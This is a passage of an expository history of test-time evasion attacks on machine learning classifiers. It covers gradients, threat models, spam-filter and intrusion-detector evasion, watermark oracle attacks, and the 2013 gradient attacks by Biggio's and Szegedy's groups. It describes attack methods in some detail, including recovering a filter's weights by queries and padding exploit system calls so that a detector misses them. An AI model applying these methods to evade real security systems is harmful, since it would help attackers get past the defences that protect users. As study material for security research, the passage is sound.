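# How security, machine learning and computer vision researchers discovered and studied test-time attacks on deep neural networks

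## What a test-time attack is, and who studied it

A test-time attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. The attacker does not change the model or its training data. For example, a spammer may reword a message until a filter lets it through, or a researcher may change the pixel values of a photograph, by amounts too small to notice, until a network names the wrong object. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, while machine learning researchers usually refer to the altered input, which they call an adversarial example. The wider field that studies attacks on learning systems, and defences against them, is called adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, reported more than 11,354 references in this field on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

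### Classifiers and gradients

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "legitimate", or the names of a thousand kinds of object. The input is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, these are the brightness values of the pixels, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and an email might become a list of word counts. The classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

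A deep neural network computes those scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The weights and constants of all the layers are the network's parameters. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as a chain of these layers that ends in a step called softmax. Softmax converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities.

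Training is the search for good parameters. The developer supplies examples with correct labels and chooses a loss function, whose value is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. An algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed a little, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. Afterwards the developer fixes the parameters and puts the model to use on new inputs. This period is called test time, or the deployment stage in NIST's terminology. Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

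The loss depends on the input as well as on the weights. An attacker can therefore hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the loss, or a label's score, changes as each pixel gets brighter. This is the gradient with respect to the input, and most of the attacks on neural networks rest on it. For a small network one can write it down by hand. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, did so for a network with a single hidden layer whose output g, between 0 and 1, is the score for "malicious":

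∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden neuron k, hₖ is that neuron's output, and wₖ is the weight from the neuron to the final score. The factors g(1 − g) and hₖ(1 − hₖ) measure how steeply the output and the neuron respond at that point. The formula multiplies the effects along each path from input to output, then adds the products. For a deeper network, each product has more factors, and standard software computes the sum automatically.

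The attack is easy to follow in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer and whose gradient is its list of weights. Consider a classifier with weights (1, −2, 2, −1) and a constant of 0.8, where a positive score means label A and a negative one means label B. For an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), the score is 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.4 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.5, so the label is A. An attacker who wants B lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. The image becomes (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0) and the score falls to −0.1, which changes the label to B. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the label. The attacker can read it directly from the gradient, whereas random noise would rarely produce it. In a deep network the gradient changes with the input, so an attacker often takes several small steps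 and recomputes the gradient after each.

### The definition

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. The attacker may use any input in a fixed set around x, and succeeds by finding an x′ in that set for which f(x′) differs from y. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define success this way in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers built to withstand such attacks. They note that researchers typically choose the set so that y is still the true label of every input in it. Without that condition, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error.

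For images, the set usually contains everything within some small distance of x. This convention suits other inputs badly. A malware author needs the altered file to still run and do its damage, but not to resemble the original. In Biggio and colleagues' test case, malicious PDF files, the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

Researchers have turned the definition into a calculation in two ways, which suit different purposes. Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and searched within it for the input with the lowest "malicious" score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey and history of the field, argue that the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor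 test of its security. An attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a slight adjustment of the defender's threshold would undo the attack.

The definition also gives a measure of resistance called robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly for every x′ in the allowed set. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and measure the share of inputs still labeled correctly. This result is an upper bound on robust accuracy because the attacks may miss some x′ that the classifier gets wrong. A weak or badly tuned attack misses more of them and makes a fragile model look robust.

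### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, for example "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign. When there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. The term "targeted" has caused some confusion because security researchers had already used it for attacks on particular inputs or a particular user. Biggio and Roli therefore call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted attacks "error-generic". NIST's taxonomy uses "targeted" in the machine learning sense when it describes evasion.

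Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may be full scores or only the predicted label. Biggio and colleagues described an intermediate case in which the attacker collects similar data, labels it using the target model, trains a surrogate model on it and attacks the surrogate using its gradient. This works to the extent that inputs made to fool one model also fool another, a property called transfer.

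These terms are not always precise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises earlier papers for using "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different assumptions, often using the same term for several of them. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all. Someone attacking a network that recognises animals, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

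Researchers study white-box attacks even though few real attackers have a copy of the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography. Under this rule, a designer should assume that the opponent knows how the system works, and should keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true. The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes make up the threat model, and a claim that a model is robust means little unless it comes with a stated threat model.

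### Measuring the change

Capping the size of a perturbation requires a way to measure it, and most work on images uses one of three measures. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, however many others changed.

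The four-pixel image above shows how much they can differ. Each of the three altered versions below brings the score to exactly −0.1 and flips the label.

| Altered image | What changed | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0) | all four pixels, by 0.1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| (0.2, 0.65, 0.55, 0.9) | two pixels, by 0.15 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9) | one pixel, by 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

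The last row is the smallest change by L0 and the largest by the other two measures. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 could make only the change in the first row, while an attacker with an L0 budget of one pixel could make only the change in the last row. A claim of robustness therefore applies to a particular measure and budget, and may not hold for others.

The most common budget in the literature is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and under this budget an attacker can change every value by up to 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. Croce and colleagues use it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and use half of it, 4/255, for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Their L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who spread that budget evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10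 picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) could change each by only about 2.3 steps, but could instead make larger changes to just a few pixels.

None of these measures matches human sight. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can substantially change most of its pixel values, yet a person sees the same picture. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance measure was perfect and used all three because earlier work had. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors caught nearly all the images that a standard set of attacks had altered within the standard budget of 8/255, and concludes that this budget is unrealistically large. Carlini and colleagues defend small-perturbation tests as a minimum requirement, arguing that any model failing them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This is plausible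 when the attacker can set pixel values directly, but less obvious when the attacker can only alter an object in front of a camera.

### Three starting points

Researchers from three parts of computer science came to these attacks with different questions.

Security researchers asked whether an opponent could defeat a given spam filter, malware detector or network intrusion detector. Machine learning usually assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Spammers break that assumption on purpose, and Biggio and colleagues concluded that ordinary accuracy tests are a poor guide to how a filter will perform against them. By 2006 security researchers had a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments, lists the field's main conferences as CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security and NDSS.

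Machine learning researchers wanted to know what a model had learned. Their main venues are NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR, all listed in Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*. Szegedy and colleagues devoted the first half of their paper to whether single neurons carry meaning, which does not involve an attacker, and then turned to adversarial examples as a second odd property of the same networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) looked for the cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In this kind of work, the adversary is largely a way to find worst cases. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, whereas a directed search may find it. Another reason they give for studying these errors is that people do not make them,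 so the errors show how far machine recognition still differs from human recognition.

Computer vision researchers, whose best-known conference is CVPR, asked how reliable recognition is. They expect a model to give an object the same label when the picture changes slightly, whether the change comes from an attacker, bad weather or a cheap lens. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), for example, opens by asking whether a single small perturbation can fool a classifier on all natural images. Part of RobustBench involves no adversary and ranks models by average accuracy on images with common kinds of corruption.

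This difference in outlook affects what counts as a problem. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, observe that the earlier papers generally dealt with systems that perform a security function, such as virus detection, while the later ones asked whether any application of machine learning is secure. A spam filter that spammers can evade has failed at its only job. If someone fools a photo-sorting program with carefully chosen noise, its users may lose nothing they care about, but the result is just as interesting to researchers who study what networks learn.

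The three labels describe the fields people started in, but many later worked across fields. NIPS, a machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on adversarial environments for computer security in 2007. Biggio and colleagues illustrated their attack on handwritten digits before they turned to PDF malware. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2013 paper on intriguing properties and the 2014 paper on their cause, and later helped to write the 2019 guide, which applies the vocabulary of security to machine learning defences. The motives have mixed too. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), on language models, gives both real adversaries and worst-case behaviour as reasons for the research.

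Researchers in each line of work were slow to read the others. Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of security and vision papers date the field from 2014, when the work on deep networks began to attract attention, and that the researchers who wrote them rediscovered things already known. They date the first attacks on learned classifiers to ten years earlier, in spam filtering.

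## Attacks on spam filters, intrusion detectors and biometric systems, 2002 to 2012

The spam attacks of 2004 had two predecessors, both from 2002, in fingerprint recognition and intrusion detection.

Matsumoto (2002), a security researcher at Yokohama National University, tested whether artificial fingers could fool fingerprint readers, which he thought might soon become widespread in mobile devices. He made fingers out of gelatin, and eleven commercial readers accepted them at very high rates. He called for "adversarial analysis" of such systems, meaning tests of their resistance to fraud as well as their accuracy. According to a press report on the mailing list Information Security News, the ingredients cost about $10. In the same report, Vance Bjorn of Digital Persona, a maker of fingerprint products, did not dispute the result but said that the process was fairly elaborate, that it had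 worked in a laboratory, and that manufacturers had many countermeasures available.

Fooling a fingerprint reader with a gelatin finger is a test-time attack, since the reader and its stored prints stay the same and only the input is false. But the attacker makes a new input instead of slightly altering a genuine one, and the new input has to pass through a sensor.

### Disguising an intrusion

The other attack of 2002 was on pH, a detector that learns a program's normal behaviour from its system calls. A running program makes these calls to have the operating system do things such as open a file or start another program. pH records a program's calls during a period without attacks and stores the runs of six consecutive calls that occur (in practice, a more compact approximation of them). Later it treats any run of six that is missing from this database as an anomaly, and it slows the program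 down as anomalies accumulate.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered an attacker who has taken control of a program and wants it to make a harmful sequence of system calls. They assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and can predict most of its database, because the same software on the same operating system behaves much the same on every machine. In what they named a mimicry attack, the attacker uses this knowledge to pad the harmful sequence with other calls until every run of six looks normal.

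The padding must not interfere with the attack. This was easy to arrange, because nearly every system call has no effect if the attacker gives it an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that does not exist. The call fails, but pH records only that the program made it.

Wagner and Soto used two finite-state machines to search for the right padding. One accepts every sequence of calls that pH classifies as normal, and the other accepts the harmful calls in order with any padding between them. A sequence that both machines accept is an attack that raises no alarm. Their program could search for one in less than a second.

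They tried this on a publicly available exploit for a file transfer server. They trained pH on hundreds of large downloads over two days and confirmed that it caught the original exploit, which made 15 system calls. The search found no padded version that would pass, because three of the calls never appeared in a usable place in the normal database. So they rewrote the exploit by hand to add an account with full privileges to the password file instead of opening an interactive session for the attacker. The new version took eight calls, and the search found a way to pad them into a sequence of more than 130 that would pass.

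Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against a stricter detector that used the same database and found no mismatches, but they did not run it as a live attack. They considered their test of one exploit, one server and one detector enough to show that the risk existed, but not how large it was. They recommended that anyone proposing a new intrusion detector analyse how well it resists evasion. Designers made their detectors stricter, for instance by also checking where in the program each call came from. In 2005, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues automated mimicry attacks against these stricter detectors in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*.

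### Good words and bad words

Spam filters were simpler to analyse and had real opponents. The popular filters were then Bayesian. They counted how often each word appeared in a user's spam and in the user's legitimate mail, and combined the counts for all the words in a new message into a probability that it was spam. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam a year after he had proposed the method. He observed that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. They were trying both, but he thought neither was working.

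At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile spam filter, described an experiment that showed how to choose words that help spam get past a filter. According to a BBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned which words helped. He used one learned classifier to find the weak points of another, knowing only which messages passed.

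The words it found were specific to the victim. *spam classification breaker* (Becker, 2004), a message to a Python mailing list, quotes the programmer Tim Peters, who explained that a spammer without access to a user's training data has to deduce which words that user's filter treats as legitimate. For Graham-Cumming these included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A participant in the discussion guessed that he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott, and took this as one reason why personal filters are hard to beat. Sending thousands of test messages to each victim is hardly worthwhile for a spammer who wants to send one message to millions of people. The same participant had seen spammers use an easier method, though rarely. They reply to something the victim posted on a public mailing list and include the victim's own text, which almost certainly contains words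 the filter treats as legitimate.

A small example shows why well-chosen words work much better than random ones. Suppose a linear filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks any message that scores above 0. A spam message contains two bad words with weights 2.0 and 1.5, so it scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds three good words with weights −1.6, −1.2 and −0.9, the score falls to −0.2 and the message passes. If the spammer also misspells the word with weight 2.0 so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score starts at 1.5, and adding only the good word with weight −1.6 lowers it to −0.1, which is enough to pass.

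A linear spam filter gives most words weights near zero, so adding them barely changes a message's score. A spammer who wants to keep the message readable should therefore change the words with the largest weights first. Biggio and Roli say this idea was behind the early attacks on linear filters, and they credit Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues with the field's first work, in 2004.

Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, such as making the advertisement harder to read, and each message that gets through brings a gain. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that will get a message past the filter, and makes them if the gain outweighs the penalty. The filter's designer can work out this best response in advance and build a filter that accounts for it.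 The calculation requires each side to know a great deal about the other, and in particular requires the spammer to know the filter's weights.

### Learning the weights by asking

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped that assumption in 2005. Their attacker can only submit inputs and see whether the filter blocks them. Biggio and Roli count their work among the pioneering black-box attacks. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) explains how such an attacker can recover a linear classifier's weights with a line search for each feature.

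Suppose the attacker starts from an input with score s and changes one feature by an amount t. If that feature has weight w, the new score is s + wt, which reaches zero when t = −s/w. The attacker cannot see the score, but can see the label change at that point. To find the point, the attacker tests the middle of an interval that contains it, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. The shorter the distance to the boundary, the larger the weight. Repeating the search for each feature from the same starting point gives all the weights up to a common factor, which the attacker does not need to know to tell which features matter most.

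This works for features that can take any value. A message either contains a word or does not, so a spammer needs a slightly different method. In the example above, the message with the first two good words added scores 3.5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.7, which is just high enough for the filter to block it. The spammer can then test candidate words by adding them to this message one at a time. If a word weighs −0.7 or less, the message will get through and the spammer will learn that the word is good. If the word is neutral, the message will still be blocked.

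One defence against this attack is to spread the weight more evenly over the words. If every good word in the example weighed −0.6, five of them would bring the score down only to 0.5, and the spammer would need six. Three added words could lower the score by 3.7 under the original weights but by only 1.8 under the uniform ones. Several researchers proposed training methods before 2010 that evened out the weights for this reason. Biggio and Roli describe these methods as heuristic and report that later ones with a theoretical basis did significantly better. However, uniform weights only force the spammer to add more words, and someone who can append a whole page of text to a message may not mind adding six words instead of three.

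The machine learning researchers Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis proposed a related defence in *Nightmare at Test Time*, presented at ICML in 2006. They assumed that an adversary would delete a limited number of features from each input after training, and they trained a classifier to do as well as possible under the worst such deletion. The filter would still catch the two-word spam message above if the adversary could delete one word, since at least 1.5 of its score would remain, but not if the adversary could delete both. Globerson and Roweis were concerned with failing sensors as well as spammers, and tested the method on handwritten digits as well as email. They assumed an adversary partly to keep the classifier from relying too heavily on any single feature.

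None of these researchers required the altered input to look like the original. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, note that attacks in the early work could change every character of an email, whereas later work on deep networks looked for the smallest possible change. They argue that this difference does not matter for security, because a machine cannot detect how much its input has been changed. Spammers are still limited in what they can change, because the altered message must work as an advertisement.

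### What spammers did

Spammers tried to evade text filters by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate email. Biggio and Roli say spammers guessed the added words from a general vocabulary. In 2005, spammers began to put their message inside an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. Large volumes of this image spam followed in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise to defeat this software. Biggio and Roli find it ironic that the noise resembled the patterns in CAPTCHAs, the distorted text puzzles that websites used to keep spam programs out. Defenders turned to classifiers trained on simple visual features, and image spam later declined.

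By 2007, criminals were already adding noise to images to make a recognition program fail while people could still read them. The noise was plainly visible, and the criminals did not need to know the program's parameters to create it.

Some of the optimism of 2003 had gone by 2008. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008), a spam filter author, wrote that machine learning had turned into "a cat and mouse game" with the spammers. He and his colleagues had expected statistical filters to free them from this because the filters could adapt by themselves.

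### A taxonomy and the first meetings

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues asked a more general question in their paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They classified attacks on learning systems in three independent ways, which the table illustrates with a spam filter.

| Property of the attack | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker can tamper with the training data. Exploratory: the attacker can change only the inputs to a trained model. | Sending mail that will end up in the filter's training set, or rewording a message to get past the finished filter |
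| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs get through. Availability: the system makes so many errors that its users cannot rely on it. | Spam in the inbox, or a filter that blocks ordinary mail |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about particular inputs. Indiscriminate: any input will do. | Getting one advertisement through, or getting any spam through |

The scheme allows eight combinations. The test-time attacks covered in this report are exploratory attacks on integrity, and poisoning is a causative attack. Later versions of the scheme added privacy violations, to cover attacks that extract information about the model or its users. Biggio and Roli based their own threat model on the scheme, adding what the attacker knows and how the attacker can alter the data. Serban and colleagues consider the original scheme broad enough to include adversarial examples against deep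 networks, and regret that later researchers often overlooked it.

The taxonomy gave people working on spam, intrusions and malware a common vocabulary, and they soon had workshops where they could meet. After the 2007 workshop at NIPS, the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on the subject. The annual Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) began in 2008. In 2012 researchers held a workshop on machine learning methods for computer security at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science (Biggio and Roli give the date as 2013). Biggio and Roli cite these events and the research published since 2004 as a sign that the field was well established before 2014.

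### The same problem in digital watermarking

Researchers studying digital watermarks had been working on nearly the same attack but did not take part in these meetings. A digital watermark is a pattern that the owner of a picture, recording or film hides in it, usually to prove ownership or trace illegal copies. A simple method adds a faint random pattern to the pixels, and a detector later checks whether an image correlates with that pattern. People should not be able to notice the watermark, and it should survive ordinary processing such as compression.

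Someone who wants to remove a watermark may have access to a detector, for example inside a media player that refuses to play illegal copies. The attacker changes the image repeatedly, checking the detector's answer each time, until the detector no longer finds the mark. Watermarking researchers call this an oracle attack. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, set it beside an evasion attack and found the same optimisation problem:

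- evasion: minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*
- oracle attack: minimise d(t) subject to g(x̃ + t) = "no watermark"

Here t is the perturbation, d(t) is its size, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The detector g replaces the classifier f, and the marked image x̃ replaces the original input x. A watermark detector is in effect a classifier with two labels. Whether attacking a watermark detector or another classifier, the attacker wants to cross the boundary between labels while changing the input as little as possible.

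The parallel extends to attacks that reconstruct the boundary. An attacker can estimate the hidden pattern by finding points where the detector's output changes. In their earlier paper, Quiring and colleagues judge one such method to be very close to that of Lowd and Meek. An attacker who knows the pattern can forge a watermark as well as remove one.

Watermarking researchers were ahead in some respects. They generally assumed that an attacker would see only a yes or no, since there is little reason for a detector to reveal more. One of their attacks estimates the slope and curvature of the decision boundary from these answers alone, and Quiring and colleagues point out that it works on classifiers unchanged. Watermarking researchers had also designed detectors that check for suspicious series of queries, such as many inputs close to the boundary. In 2018, Quiring and colleagues knew of no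 work that had tried this defense in adversarial machine learning.

They also tested whether attack methods from machine learning work against watermarks, using a scheme called Broken Arrows. They trained a deep network on 40,000 marked and unmarked images to imitate the scheme's detector, then used the network's gradient to alter 250 marked images. The detector no longer found the watermark in any of them, and the image quality was comparable to that achieved in an earlier public contest to break the scheme. Random noise of similar size was much less effective. Specialists who had studied Broken Arrows by hand had removed the watermark with less damage to the image, but the new attack required little knowledge of the scheme.

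A watermark designer can choose the boundary fairly freely, while a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data. The white-box attack also has no real counterpart in watermarking, because an attacker who knows the watermark can already defeat it. These differences help to explain why some methods do not transfer, but they hardly explain why the two groups took so long to study each other's work. In WIFS's *Special Sessions* (2019), the organisers of a session at the information forensics workshop were still urging the two communities to adopt each other's methods, and pointed to their own decades of experience with adversaries.

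### The hope placed in nonlinear classifiers

Almost all the attacks on learned filters described so far exploited the simplicity of linear classifiers, which give a word the same weight in every message. By about 2010, many researchers suspected that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

One popular nonlinear classifier was the support vector machine with an RBF kernel. It scores an input x by comparing it with examples from the training set:

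f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its label, +1 for malicious or −1 for harmless. The exponential measures how similar x and xᵢ are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that γ controls. Training sets the constant b and the weight αᵢ of each example. The effect of changing one feature now depends on all the others, because together they determine which training examples are near x, so an attacker can no longer make a single list of good words and use it in every message.

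Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov appeared to confirm the suspicion in 2013, when they built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. In a passage that Biggio and Roli quote, they reported that the most aggressive strategy they could think of succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files when the detector used an RBF kernel. They had no "rigorous mathematical explanation" for this, but supposed that the nonlinear transformation was so hard to invert that it hid the important features from the attacker.

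Biggio and Roli think Šrndić and Laskov tested the wrong attack, one suited to linear classifiers. Its failure is little evidence of how a nonlinear classifier would fare against an attack designed for it. An attacker only needs to know which small change to the file would lower its score, not how to invert the transformation, and the gradient attack published that same year provided a way to find that change.

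## Two independent discoveries of gradient attacks in 2013

Two groups published gradient attacks on neural networks in the last four months of 2013. One, led by researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy, worked in computer security and studied whether a malware author could evade a nonlinear detector. The other, mostly from Google and New York University, was studying what deep networks learn from pictures. The second group's paper appeared three months later, but none of the thirteen works it cites is about security.

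### From a PDF detector to the gradient

The security group investigated why a PDF malware detector had seemed almost impossible to evade. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) had presented the detector at NDSS in February, in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. They report that the evasion strategy that had failed against their RBF classifier worked half the time against a linear one. Biggio quotes this passage in a 2025 keynote.

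Biggio and Roli recall that this made them ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for the nonlinear classifier instead. Šrndić and Laskov joined the work and, with six others, co-wrote the paper that disproved their own guess about nonlinear classifiers. It came out in September at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference.

Earlier evasion methods had covered linear classifiers and a limited class of others. Biggio and colleagues wanted one that worked on any classifier whose score has a gradient, and they credit the idea to a technique for kernel classifiers that Polina Golland had published in 2002. Their attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the input with the lowest score within a fixed distance:

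minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The score g is positive for inputs the detector classifies as malicious and negative for the rest. The hat on ĝ means the attacker may have only an estimate of the score, taken from a surrogate model. The budget d_max stands for the effort or damage the attacker can accept, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense.

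The attack uses gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. If a step takes the input outside the permitted region, the attack moves it back to the region's edge. It stops when a step barely lowers the score.

For the support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

Each training example xᵢ contributes one term. Moving against the gradient takes the input away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby harmless ones. Distant examples have almost no effect.

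Descent can go wrong in regions that contain no training examples, because nothing in training determines the score there. The score may be flat, which leaves the attacker stuck with an input that the detector still flags. A surrogate may also give a low score where the real detector would not. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

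The sum runs over n legitimate examples that the attacker collected. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how common inputs like x are among legitimate ones. The attacker now gains by resembling legitimate data as well as by lowering the score, and λ sets the balance. The group called this the mimicry component, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. The mimicry component makes the route less direct, so an attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

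### Digits and malicious files

The first demonstration used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 100 of these images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered an image of a 3. The changes across all 784 pixels could total at most 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, and the attack reached this limit in 500 steps. Without the density term, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The group limited the total change but did not try to hide it from human viewers.

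The main test was on PDF files. The detectors represented each file as a list of about 100 numbers, each counting how often a certain keyword occurs in the file's structure. An attacker can easily raise these counts, because the PDF format allows anyone to append a new version with extra objects. Existing objects cannot be safely removed, so the attack only added keywords, up to 50. Because the counts are whole numbers, the attack chose at each step the possible change that best matched the gradient.

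The group used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They split these into training and test halves five times and averaged the results. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files evaded detection as the attacker was allowed to make more changes.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack evaded the linear detector almost every time after adding 5 to 10 keywords. A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized". The RBF detector was harder to evade. Neural networks with a single hidden layer seemed much more robust still, as long as the attack used only the gradient of the score.

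Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in the network's output. The network's gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the output. This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but about 0.001 when g is 0.999. When the factor is this small, a step barely lowers the score, and for many malicious files the descent stopped almost immediately. The density term still gave the attack a direction in these regions, and adding it made evasion of the networks much more frequent. It also helped against the RBF detector for at least one setting of γ, but it made the attack on the linear detector less effective.

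In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what kind of classifier it was, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker trained a surrogate on 100 other files, using the real detector's labels. Without the density term, attacks computed on the surrogate evaded the real detector only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the 100 files came from the same small collection as the detector's training data. A real attacker would have to find files that matched that data equally well.

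These results refute the near-immunity that Šrndić and Laskov had reported, but the nonlinear RBF classifier was harder to evade than the linear one in this experiment too. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov themselves used the gradient attack in 2014 to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Biggio and colleagues suggested adding attack files to the training set, or fitting a detector more tightly around the legitimate files so that an attacker would have to imitate them closely. They expected that better security would probably lead to more false alarms.

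### Blind spots in deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues began with a common way of interpreting a neuron, which is to collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In AlexNet, the deep network that had won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, one neuron responded most to white flowers. The group then did the same with random combinations of neurons from the same layer and found sets of images that had just as much in common, such as a set of white dogs. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activity as a whole, and that single neurons have no special role.

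The evidence for this was informal. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, his slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that people are very good at finding a common theme in random collections.

The second half of the paper examined how the network's output changes when an image is altered slightly. Many learning methods assume that a small enough change to an input does not change its label, which is nearly always true when people label images. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether it was also true of deep networks. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected that changing the label would require visible changes to the background or the object's shape, and were surprised that almost invisible changes were enough.

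They looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier f give image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition keeps all m pixel values between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with an easier one:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

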